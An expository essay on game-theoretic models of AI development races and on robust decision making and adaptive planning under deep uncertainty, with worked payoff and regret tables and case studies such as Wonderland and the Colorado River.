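A company that lets its AI agent change ten servers and then waits an hour will finish later than a competitor that changes all ten thousand at once. How long it can wait without falling too far behind depends on the competitor. Game theory can model this dependence, which GATE and DICE leave out. It is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller lists the players, their options and what each outcome is worth to them, and then usually looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

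### Spending a lead on safety

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

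A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss the team feels when a rival wins safely. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − D. It has two options to compare:

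- letting the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e)
- undercutting the leader, which is worth just under s − D

Undercutting is worthwhile when s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being undercut is therefore D/e, which leaves a 1 − D/e chance of disaster. If D is at least e, the leader can be completely safe.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. The follower's expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. To win itself, it would have to reduce its safety below 0.3, which would also bring its payoff below 0.3, so it gains nothing by undercutting. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower would have got 0.36 by waiting and almost 0.4 by undercutting. With e = 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without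 being undercut is 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

This matches the paper's formula. Lower levels of safety can also be stable, if the leader expects the follower to choose a safety level so low that the follower would rather lose than win at that level. The paper doesn't consider those cases, so its formula gives the safest of the stable outcomes.

Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the capabilities the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1, so the largest possible gap in capability equals the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

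| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The paper's abstract claims that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The formulas only partly support this. Complete ignorance is always safest, but at an enmity of 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, as the body of the paper acknowledges. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner takes risks when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, however strong both are.

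Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table, but here too there is an exception. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, with enmity at 0.5) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Armstrong and his co-authors still conclude that merging teams is usually helpful. They also recommend building trust and joint projects to reduce enmity, and steering research towards kinds of AI where skimping on safety saves little time.

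### Luck and information about rivals

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call this a strong assumption and add luck. If two states have net performance k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and an 88% chance if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100%, as Armstrong assumed.

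More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety increases the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and his co-authors test whether sharing information about capabilities would make a race safer. Two states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so publishing every state's capability is normally safer than leaving each to know only its own. They mention Albert Einstein, who said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

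Applying this to AI requires knowing how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Publishing exact capabilities could therefore be dangerous if more computing power is enough to turn today's systems into transformative AI, but it looks much safer if the field still needs a new idea. The model does not establish which of these conditions holds.

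### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises in advance to share any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong's model to study this proposal. The two-team example shows why sharing could help. Suppose the winner of a safe race hands a share w of the prize to the loser, so that winning is worth 1 − w and losing 1 − e + w. Repeating the follower's comparison with these values, the leader can afford safety of

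s = D × (1 − w) / (e − 2w), up to a maximum of 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% without sharing, 70% if the winner gives up a quarter of the prize and 40% if it gives up two-fifths. Sharing two-fifths also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 (a 20% chance of a prize worth 1) to 0.36 (a 60% chance of keeping 0.6), and the follower's from 0 to 0.24.

However, the follower slows down before the race ends and is paid only afterwards, by a company that may then be very hard to force to pay. If the follower thinks the promise is worthless, it will decide as if w were zero, and the chance of disaster returns to 80%. A clause that courts could enforce against the winner would therefore be worth far more than a generous but voluntary one.

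### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the contest between the United States and China to a single choice. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with a probability x below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

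Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25. The gain is then 20. The table shows what one country can expect.

| Cost c | Its choice | If the rival stays at baseline | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

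When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would get 60 if they chose the baseline. When the cost is 30, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers the baseline if it expects its rival to choose it too, and prefers to accelerate otherwise. An agreement could then hold without punishments, provided each side believes the other will keep it.

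Much of the debate about AI races is over which of these games countries are playing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it is the second, which they call a trust dilemma. They say that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also deny that racing is in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

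Abraham and her co-authors also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any of them. Suppose the cost is 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries agree to keep to the baseline until one sees the other accelerate, after which both accelerate for good. Leaving aside profits made along the way, a cheater gets 70 if AGI arrives before the other country reacts and 50 if it arrives later. Keeping the agreement yields 60, so cheating is worthwhile only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the cheater is caught. Policy can make that less likely through faster verification. Inspectors who need a month to detect cheating could sustain an agreement that would collapse if they needed three years.

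Repetition looks less helpful in a second RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which also models the United States and China but lets them sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Repeated play, "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike make the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation.

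### Stopping where a rival can see it

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what it would take for such companies to stop.

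Two companies advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. The further the leading company goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. A company benefits from continuing as long as the percentage increase in its future profits exceeds the added chance of disaster. For example, if another month would raise future profits by 3%, continuing is worthwhile at an added risk of 2% but not at 4%.

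In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. Each can stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, can become an equilibrium. If companies also suspect each other of being unwilling ever to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. When trust is moderate, immediate stopping and racing to disaster are both possible.

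At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both sides stop early, because each loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. Early stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still. Armstrong and his co-authors found a different danger, which came from knowing how capable a rival is rather than whether it has stopped. An inspectorate could in principle verify that a training run has ended without publishing how capable the resulting model is.

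### Imitation instead of calculation

Evolutionary models do not assume that players calculate an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a hundred virtual developers that race in pairs and copy strategies that seem to work. A developer either always follows safety precautions, always ignores them, or starts safely and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round. After comparing payoffs, player A copies player B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))), where f is a player's average payoff and β, set at 0.1, determines how strongly the difference in payoffs affects copying. Occasionally a player tries a different strategy at random. The researchers then calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails.

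Safe developers need W rounds to finish and incur a cost in each. Unsafe developers work s times as fast but, with probability p, lose everything they have gained. Each round offers a small benefit (4 in the main runs), and there is a large prize B at the end (10,000 in the main runs). In a short race of, say, 100 rounds, the prize far outweighs the benefits from the individual rounds. The table shows the average prize per round when s = 1.5, in units of B/W.

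| Risk of losing everything | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe player against a safe one | Safe player against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones when the risk p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But safe behaviour spreads only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between these thresholds, developers face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which unsafe behaviour takes over although everyone would be better off without it. Regulation helps in this range. At a risk of 60%, enforcing the precautions raises each developer's payoff from 0.30 to 0.50. At 20%, it lowers the payoff from 0.60 to 0.50 and slows innovation that Han and his co-authors consider beneficial. Above 78%, safe behaviour prevails without regulation.

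In a very long race, such as one of a million rounds, the per-round benefits matter more than the final prize, and the chance of getting caught matters more than speed. Developers then tend to act safely even where the risk is low, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should sometimes encourage risk-taking by monitoring less. With more than two developers, individual and collective interests conflict under a wider range of conditions, and in a short race there are no longer any conditions under which safety prevails by itself. The group later studied rewards and sanctions that competitors apply to one another, and Abraham and colleagues list these among the mechanisms that can promote cooperation.

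The recommendation to regulate less depends on whose welfare counts. Han and his co-authors measure social welfare as the average benefit to the developers. They also tested a version in which the participants share the setback, which left the short-race thresholds unchanged, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. The model therefore favours unsafe development even at a 30% risk of disaster. That might be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product launch, but not if it is a pandemic. Imitation also describes many companies releasing many products better than it describes a single race to transformative AI, where there may be no earlier winner to copy.

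### Which results survive a change of assumptions

Reducing how much the loser loses is the most robust intervention across these models. Lower enmity makes the race safer in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, and a smaller first-mover advantage makes cooperation easier in the RAND report. The warning about extra competitors also holds in most cases, but not in the one with private information.

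The models give mixed support for keeping a large lead. In Armstrong's two-team race, a longer lead always allows more safety. Emery-Xu and his co-authors describe a dynamic model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A government that tries to stay far ahead of a bitter rival for safety is therefore relying on an assumption that does not hold in Stafford's model.

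*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players can race however large the catastrophe they risk. The RAND table contains a version of this problem. If one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does, so accelerating leaves the other 20 better off regardless of the size of c. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium even if c stands for human extinction.

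That result depends on the assumption that one accelerating country creates all the risk. Suppose instead that each accelerating country adds its own cost of 30. Against an accelerating rival, a country then gets 10 by staying at the baseline and nothing by accelerating too. Slowing down is now better whatever the rival does, so the countries are no longer trapped in a race. Abraham and her co-authors list the original assumption as one that future work could change, but they also call their model "mathematically neutral", which seems too generous when this one simplification determines whether racing can be stable.

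All the models of countries in this section also treat a state as one rational player. The RAND report assumes that governments guide their companies' choices, although it acknowledges that companies and researchers run overlapping races of their own. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stresses American leadership in AI, while Hassabis and Amodei, whose companies contribute to that leadership, said they would welcome a general pause. No single value of c represents all these views. An election could replace the people who made an agreement, and an agency might hide bad news from ministers. Two governments can also interpret the same evidence differently, whereas both players in the RAND model perceive the same risks and benefits. Games such as Intelligence Rising, in which people play the governments and companies, can include some of these disagreements.

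Modellers can reply that they never meant to describe a real government. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers to focus on the order of the payoffs in their tables and give little weight to the specific numbers. Abraham and her co-authors want policymakers to be able to distinguish risks that come from the technology from risks that come from incentives, which countries might change by agreement. This is a good defence of the simple models, as long as someone varies the assumptions. Two officials who disagree about a treaty may discover that one expects a second reckless developer to add a lot of danger and the other expects it to add almost none. They could then ask engineers about that, which is likely to be more productive than arguing about whether the other country can be trusted.

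## Testing policies against many possible futures

A policy for transformative AI depends on dozens of assumptions, and no expert can say reliably whether many of them are true. In robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts test each proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations in which it fails, revise the policy and test it again. They want a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across many futures and value systems, even if it is not the best in any of them.

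The idea grew partly out of an argument about war models. In 1982, as the British fleet sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who built combat simulations to predict the coming war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions. In 1993 Steven Bankes, one of Lempert's co-authors, answered that a model that can't predict can still compute what follows from each set of assumptions, and that a planner can learn a lot from whether a conclusion holds under nearly all of them or only under a few.

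### Framing the problem

Analysts begin by sorting everything relevant under four letters, XLRM. For AI, the lists might start like this:

- X, the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control: how fast AI improves, how hard it is to make safe, whether other governments copy a restriction
- L, the policy levers: licences, caps on computing power, money for safety research
- R, the relationships that connect levers and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer model
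- M, the measures by which the parties judge the results: lives lost, income, how widely people share the gains

A future consists of one value for every X and one version of R. In the formula for expected value, R supplies *f* and M supplies *u*, though the analysts may use several versions of each. They add the probabilities *p* late in the analysis, if at all.

A model with 43 uncertain inputs, each of which can take ten values, has 10⁴³ possible futures, more than any computer can run. Analysts therefore run a sample, often a Latin hypercube sample. For 5,000 runs, this method divides each input's range into 5,000 slices and uses every slice once, so the sample covers each input's whole range.

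A model may be a bad choice for R even if it predicts well. Lempert and colleagues considered International Futures, a detailed simulation of 162 countries, but its equations assume that markets keep working throughout the century. It therefore could not simulate a market breakdown or test whether a policy would prevent one. Epoch AI's GATE has a similar limitation for AI governance, because it cannot represent a policy failing by provoking a race. Lempert and his colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out an important one, because analysts can remove an absurd future later.

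### Regret in a small example

Suppose a government is comparing three policies: light rules, strict licensing, and light rules that tighten when a warning sign reaches a set level. Progress in AI may be slow or fast, and making AI safe may be easy or hard. The invented scores below run from 0 to 100.

| Policy | Slow, easy | Slow, hard | Fast, easy | Fast, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
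| Strict licensing | 70 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Light rules with a trigger | 90 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

Regret(policy, future) = best score in that future − score of this policy in that future

When progress is fast and safety is hard, the best score is 50. Light rules therefore have a regret of 50 there, and the trigger policy has a regret of 10. Doing the same for every column gives this table:

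| Policy | Slow, easy | Slow, hard | Fast, easy | Fast, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Light rules with a trigger | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The trigger policy doesn't have the highest score outright in any future, but it is never more than 10 points behind the best policy. A planner who looked only at each policy's worst score would choose strict licensing instead, because its worst score is 50 and the trigger policy's is 40. That planner would give up 20 points in both easy futures to gain 10 in the fast, hard one.

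If the trigger fires late in the scenario where progress is fast and safety is hard, the government tightens the rules only after much of the damage has happened. The trigger policy's score there falls from 40 to 10, and its largest regret rises to 40. Strict licensing then does best, with a largest regret of 30. The trigger policy stays ahead only if it scores more than 20 in that scenario, and the government can use this threshold to work out how much delay is tolerable.

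The statistician L. J. Savage described the rule of choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Under this rule, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose someone adds an emergency halt to the original list, with scores of 10, 30, 10 and 90. Its score of 90 in the fast, hard future raises the regret there to 40 for strict licensing and 50 for the trigger policy (firing on time). Strict licensing now beats the trigger policy, although neither has changed and the halt, with a maximum regret of 90, is a poor choice by the same rule. Lempert and colleagues list other faults that Savage recognised, including too much sensitivity to unlikely disasters. They use regret to search for weaknesses and leave the final choice to people.

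### Finding the conditions for failure

After thousands of runs, the analysts may have several hundred futures in which a policy failed, each described by dozens of numbers. Scenario discovery is the search for a short description that covers most of the failures, such as "progress is fast and regulators are slow". A common tool for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published the underlying work in 1999 as a way of "bump hunting" in data with many variables, and *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* cites it. The algorithm works as follows:

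1. Start with a box that contains all the futures.
2. For each input, try removing the 5% of futures with the highest values, then try removing the 5% with the lowest values instead.
3. Keep whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat until the box becomes too small or further cuts stop helping, then widen any side where restoring some futures raises the share of failures.
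5. If many failures lie outside the box, set aside the futures inside it and look for a second box.

For example, suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. Removing the 50 with the slowest progress, none of which are failures, raises the share of failures from 20% to 21%. Removing the 50 with the fastest progress, including 20 failures, would lower it to 19%, so PRIM makes the first cut. After many cuts, the box might contain 250 futures, including 180 failures. It then covers 90% of all failures, and 72% of its futures are failures. In a smaller box with 150 futures and 135 failures, that share would rise to 90%, but the box would miss about a third of all failures. The analyst has to choose between them. PRIM is "patient" because it removes only a few futures at a time, which limits the harm from one bad early cut.

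*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) uses the reservoirs that supply Boston to show the benefit of a short description. Planners wanted to know which climates would prevent the existing system from meeting demand in at least 95% of years. Working backwards from that target, they divided possible climates into two groups, which Helgeson calls "Too Dry" and "Wet Enough". Climate scientists then need to judge only how likely the "Too Dry" group is, rather than forecast dozens of variables.

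However, "Too Dry" covers both slight and severe shortages, and the division fits only the policy the planners started from. Because more rain makes up for hotter weather, the line between the two groups also slopes, and a PRIM box, whose sides don't slope, would describe it badly.

### The Wonderland study

In 2003, Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on sustainable development. They adapted Wonderland, a small system dynamics model, to represent a rich North and a poorer South. Economic growth adds pollution, while innovation reduces pollution per unit of output at what they call the decoupling rate. Once pollution passes a threshold, the environment's capacity to support people declines, and nobody can observe the threshold before that happens. Today's governments therefore choose a policy without knowing how serious the problem is. Once later governments see damage, they respond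 according to their own values.

The researchers used four measures. Two covered income and life expectancy, one for the North and one for the whole world, and the other two added the environment to each. Each score is roughly an average yearly rate of improvement. By the world measure of income and life expectancy, the twentieth century scored 2.1%, while the 1930s and 1940s alone would score below 1%. A regret of one percentage point over a century is therefore a large loss.

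They first tried 16 fixed policies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. Slight Speed-Up, which added one point in both regions, scored well on the North's income and life expectancy but very badly on the world environmental measure wherever growth outpaced decoupling. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but wasted money where the problem would mostly have gone away without it. Each of the 16 policies failed badly on at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

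Slight Speed-Up performed well by all four measures in versions of three futures written by the Global Scenario Group, including a grim one called Barbarization, so it would have passed a test that used only those three scenarios. But slightly different assumptions about Barbarization could make Slight Speed-Up fail catastrophically.

The researchers next tested policies that could adapt. Under No Increase, governments had to make decoupling keep pace with economic growth from 2010, however much effort that took. This did better, but a computer search then found its worst future, in which the environment was resilient and faster decoupling in the South cost about ten times what past experience suggested. The policy wrecked the Southern economy to prevent a problem that hardly existed. In that future it scored −7% by the world environmental measure, while the best alternative scored 6%.

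They then added a "safety valve", which relaxed the target whenever the yearly cost exceeded 1% of a region's output. This version's regret exceeded two percentage points in only 51 of the 2,278 sampled futures. In the worst future the search found, growth was fast, cleaner production was expensive, and people were highly vulnerable to pollution. The safety valve kept the economy growing while pollution caused waves of epidemics. It scored −10%, but even the best policy on the list scored −2%. Doing better would have required other measures, such as public health programmes, which Wonderland didn't include.

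Lempert and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to reject the safety valve. In the 51 bad futures, the best alternative was a policy with looser targets that governments enforced at any cost. That policy had lower expected regret than the safety valve only if each bad future was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. At ten times the likelihood, the 51 futures would have a combined probability of 510/2,737, or about 19%. A government should therefore keep the safety valve unless it thinks the chance of such a future is close to one in five.

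RAND experts, standing in for the parties to a real debate, then proposed surprises: a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing familiar to us. The study found that these surprises cast little doubt on the safety valve, though the breakthrough lowered the required odds from nearly ten to about five, a combined probability of about 12%.

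Lempert and his colleagues say that the study is too simple to support real policy conclusions. It also ignores how one region's choice affects another's, which would be a serious omission in a study of AI.

### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and to Mexico. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand through 2060. RAND's *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (2012) describes how its researchers helped identify the system's weaknesses and evaluate the options.

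The team combined possible river flows with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the system would operate, which gave 23,508 futures. It ran each one through the Bureau's simulation of the river. Using scenario discovery, the team found that the system in the lower basin was in danger if the long-term average flow at the Lee Ferry measuring point fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

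The states and other participants then assembled four packages of measures such as water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. In the simulation, a manager introduced the next measure in the package whenever reservoir levels or recent flows fell too low. All four packages reduced the shortages, but none removed them in every future. The study set out the trade-offs between reliability and cost and identified measures worth starting soon, without prescribing a single plan.

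The Bureau continued to use these methods. It funded the research in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin*, which builds on an earlier search for rules to operate Lake Mead under eight objectives. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) cites the unexpected severity and length of the drought at the time as a sign of how uncertain the river's future is.

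Seven states with competing claims used the analysis in a real planning process, which is a substantial achievement. But the study didn't compare this process with ordinary planning, so it doesn't show that the analysis led to better decisions. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) claims that this family of methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. The Colorado study is consistent with that claim but doesn't prove it.

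The states also had advantages that AI policymakers lack. They shared a detailed model of the river, more than a century of recorded or reconstructed flow data, and a 1922 legal agreement that already divided the water.

### Proposals for AI governance

RAND says it uses robust decision making in fields including water planning, energy and coastal resilience. Researchers have proposed applying the method to the governance of transformative AI, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a completed study that does so in full.

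Max Reddel proposes one method in a series of articles. Its introduction, *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, is for policy researchers who want to use computer simulation. He suggests starting with an agent-based model, in which each simulated company, user or regulator follows its own rules and reacts to the others. The analyst would then let an optimisation program search for promising policies and explore the futures in which they fail. Reddel sketches two applications, one to fairness and one to existential risk. In the fairness sketch, developers choose algorithms according to their idea of fairness, people from different groups experience the results, and regulators tighten or loosen the rules in response. He calls the sketches very rough and preliminary, but they fill a gap in the Wonderland study by simulating actors that respond to one another.

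A 2026 project proposal recommends building an open-source model for organisations that work on AI policy, possibly with a consultancy to adapt it for each one. Its author argues that most AI scenarios so far address strategic questions, such as whether publishing model weights makes misuse easier, and that plans also need operational and tactical detail. An operational question is whether governments should buy spare chip-making machines in case an attack destroys the manufacturer's stock. A tactical question is whom a policy organisation would call, and which draft it would offer, if it had two days to influence the American response to a siege of Taiwan.

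The Taiwan case shows why a handful of written scenarios may be too few. The proposal lists three forms of Chinese action, four possible outcomes for the island's chip factories, and several preparations the United States might have made. With only three preparations, each either made or not, there are 3 × 4 × 2³ = 96 combinations, not counting differences in Europe's response or the state of AI.

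The author admits that policy organisations may have no time for such a tool, and that if they all use versions of the same model, they may all make the same mistake. The second problem seems more serious to me than the author suggests, because independent errors are one of the few protections available when nobody can validate a model.

A larger obstacle is R, the model that links policies to outcomes, because no simulation of AI development is accepted the way the seven states accepted the Bureau's river model. Analysts could respond by testing every policy in several rival models, for example one in which companies race and one in which progress depends mainly on investment. If a policy did well in all of them, there would be some reason to call it robust, but it could still fail if the models shared a mistake.

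*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) simulates an organisation that decides how much authority to give an AI system, and tests the organisation's rules when the system's behaviour is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. The rules reduce the AI's authority when its behaviour gets worse and restore it as the evidence improves. The simulation stress-tests a policy for governing AI, but it updates probabilities throughout and covers delegation inside an organisation, not transformative AI. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites RAND's guide to robust decision making and a British study that used the method to evaluate state support for nuclear power.

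### The dispute over robustness and expected value

People who prefer expected value can object that robust decision making only hides the probabilities. In the Wonderland study, Lempert and colleagues discarded every future in which the South's population in 2050 was below 7 billion or above 15 billion, which in effect gives those futures a probability of zero. When they averaged regrets, they gave equal weight to all the futures in which the safety valve succeeded, and did the same for those in which it failed. Accepting a policy because it fails in only 2% of the sample is also a judgement about likelihood, and is less visible than a stated probability.

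The "ten times as likely" result shows how this can mislead. If the analysts had sampled the bad region ten times as densely, as they say a more sophisticated design might, they would have found about 510 bad futures instead of 51. Each would then need to be only about as likely as any other future to justify abandoning the safety valve. The combined probability required would still be about 19%, so that is the better number to give a minister.

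Lempert and his co-authors still use probabilities. Instead of asking experts for the probability of everything at the start, they first improve the policies and then ask about the few futures that could still change the choice. They say this inverts the usual practice but is consistent with Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

The version of the invented example in which the trigger fires late shows the advantage. Suppose the three futures other than fast progress with hard safety are equally likely. The trigger policy then has a higher expected score than strict licensing if the chance of fast progress with hard safety is below 25%, and a lower one if it is above. Two officials who put that chance at 5% and 20% can therefore both support the trigger policy, although their estimates differ by a factor of four. An official who puts it at 40% would favour strict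 licensing on the same measure, but the three of them would only have to argue about that one probability.

Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, by contrast, always means choosing strict licensing here, even if everyone agrees that the chance is 5%. The government would then give up more than 10 points of expected score to guard against one unlikely future. That is hard to justify when people have good reason to trust the 5%, but easier when the figure comes from whoever argued most confidently.

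A group can get the answer it wants by choosing which futures to include. Lempert and his colleagues recommend a very diverse set, to which each party can add the futures it fears. This is a good safeguard if the policy's opponents take part. But they also say that participants might remove the future in which the safety valve performs worst without seriously considering it. A group that removes every future in which its favourite policy fails will always find that policy robust, so it should agree on the grounds for exclusion before it sees the results.

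Testing a policy against a large sample of futures doesn't protect against a possibility that nobody thought to put in the model. Expected-value calculations have the same weakness, because an analyst can't assign a probability to a future they haven't considered.

Helgeson offers one explanation for why the two sides often misunderstand each other. Applied methods for deep uncertainty often have no clear rule for choosing the best option, which puzzles decision theorists. He argues that these methods mainly help at an earlier stage, in working out which options and possible states of the world deserve attention. An expected-value calculation could have ranked the 16 fixed policies in the Wonderland study, but it would not have produced the safety valve, which came from studying why the earlier policies failed. Still, someone who believes in expected value could do the same search and attach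 probabilities at the end.

Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the goal as choosing actions that manage uncertainty instead of relying on science to remove it. In the invented example, a government can do little about how hard AI is to make safe, but it can do something about a late trigger. Raising the trigger policy's score in that case from 10 to above 20 would make its largest regret smaller than that of strict licensing, whatever probabilities the officials believe.

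## Policies that change when a warning sign appears

In the regret table, the policy with a trigger came out best only if the trigger fired early enough. Adaptive planning is a set of methods for designing such policies. Planners decide beforehand which indicators to watch (the signposts), which reading should change the policy (the trigger), and what they will do when that reading occurs. They can then start acting on a bad reading immediately, without first arguing about it.

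### Finding the assumptions that could break a plan

James Dewar, who compared the internet with the printing press, developed assumption-based planning with colleagues at RAND. It begins with a plan that already exists. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could break them).
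3. Choose signposts that would show one of these assumptions failing.
4. Plan shaping actions, which make the failure less likely.
5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for the failure in case it happens anyway.

Suppose a government wants to control dangerous AI by licensing large data centres. The plan assumes that nobody can train a dangerous model without a large data centre. This assumption is load-bearing, because the licences would miss some developers if it were false, and it is vulnerable, because algorithms keep getting more efficient. A good signpost would be the least computing power anyone has used to reproduce last year's best model. One shaping action would be to help companies protect their training methods from theft, and one hedge would be to draft a law that covers smaller developers. The government doesn't need a signpost for the assumption that data centres use electricity,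 which is load-bearing but unlikely to fail.

If drafting and passing that law takes two years, a signpost that gives six months' warning is of little use. Dewar therefore treats warning time as part of choosing a signpost. The first step is probably the hardest, because people rarely list an assumption that everyone in the room shares. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of the book, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

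### How to draw a map of pathways

Dewar's method doesn't cover the order in which a planner should use several policies. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined a later version of it with a method that does. Their central concept is a policy's tipping point, the condition under which the policy stops meeting its objectives. A dyke that can cope with 50 centimetres of sea level rise reaches its tipping point at 50 centimetres. The date when this happens, the dyke's "sell-by date", depends on how fast the sea rises, so it differs between scenarios. Haasnoot and colleagues say a rough estimate of this date is enough, for instance 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

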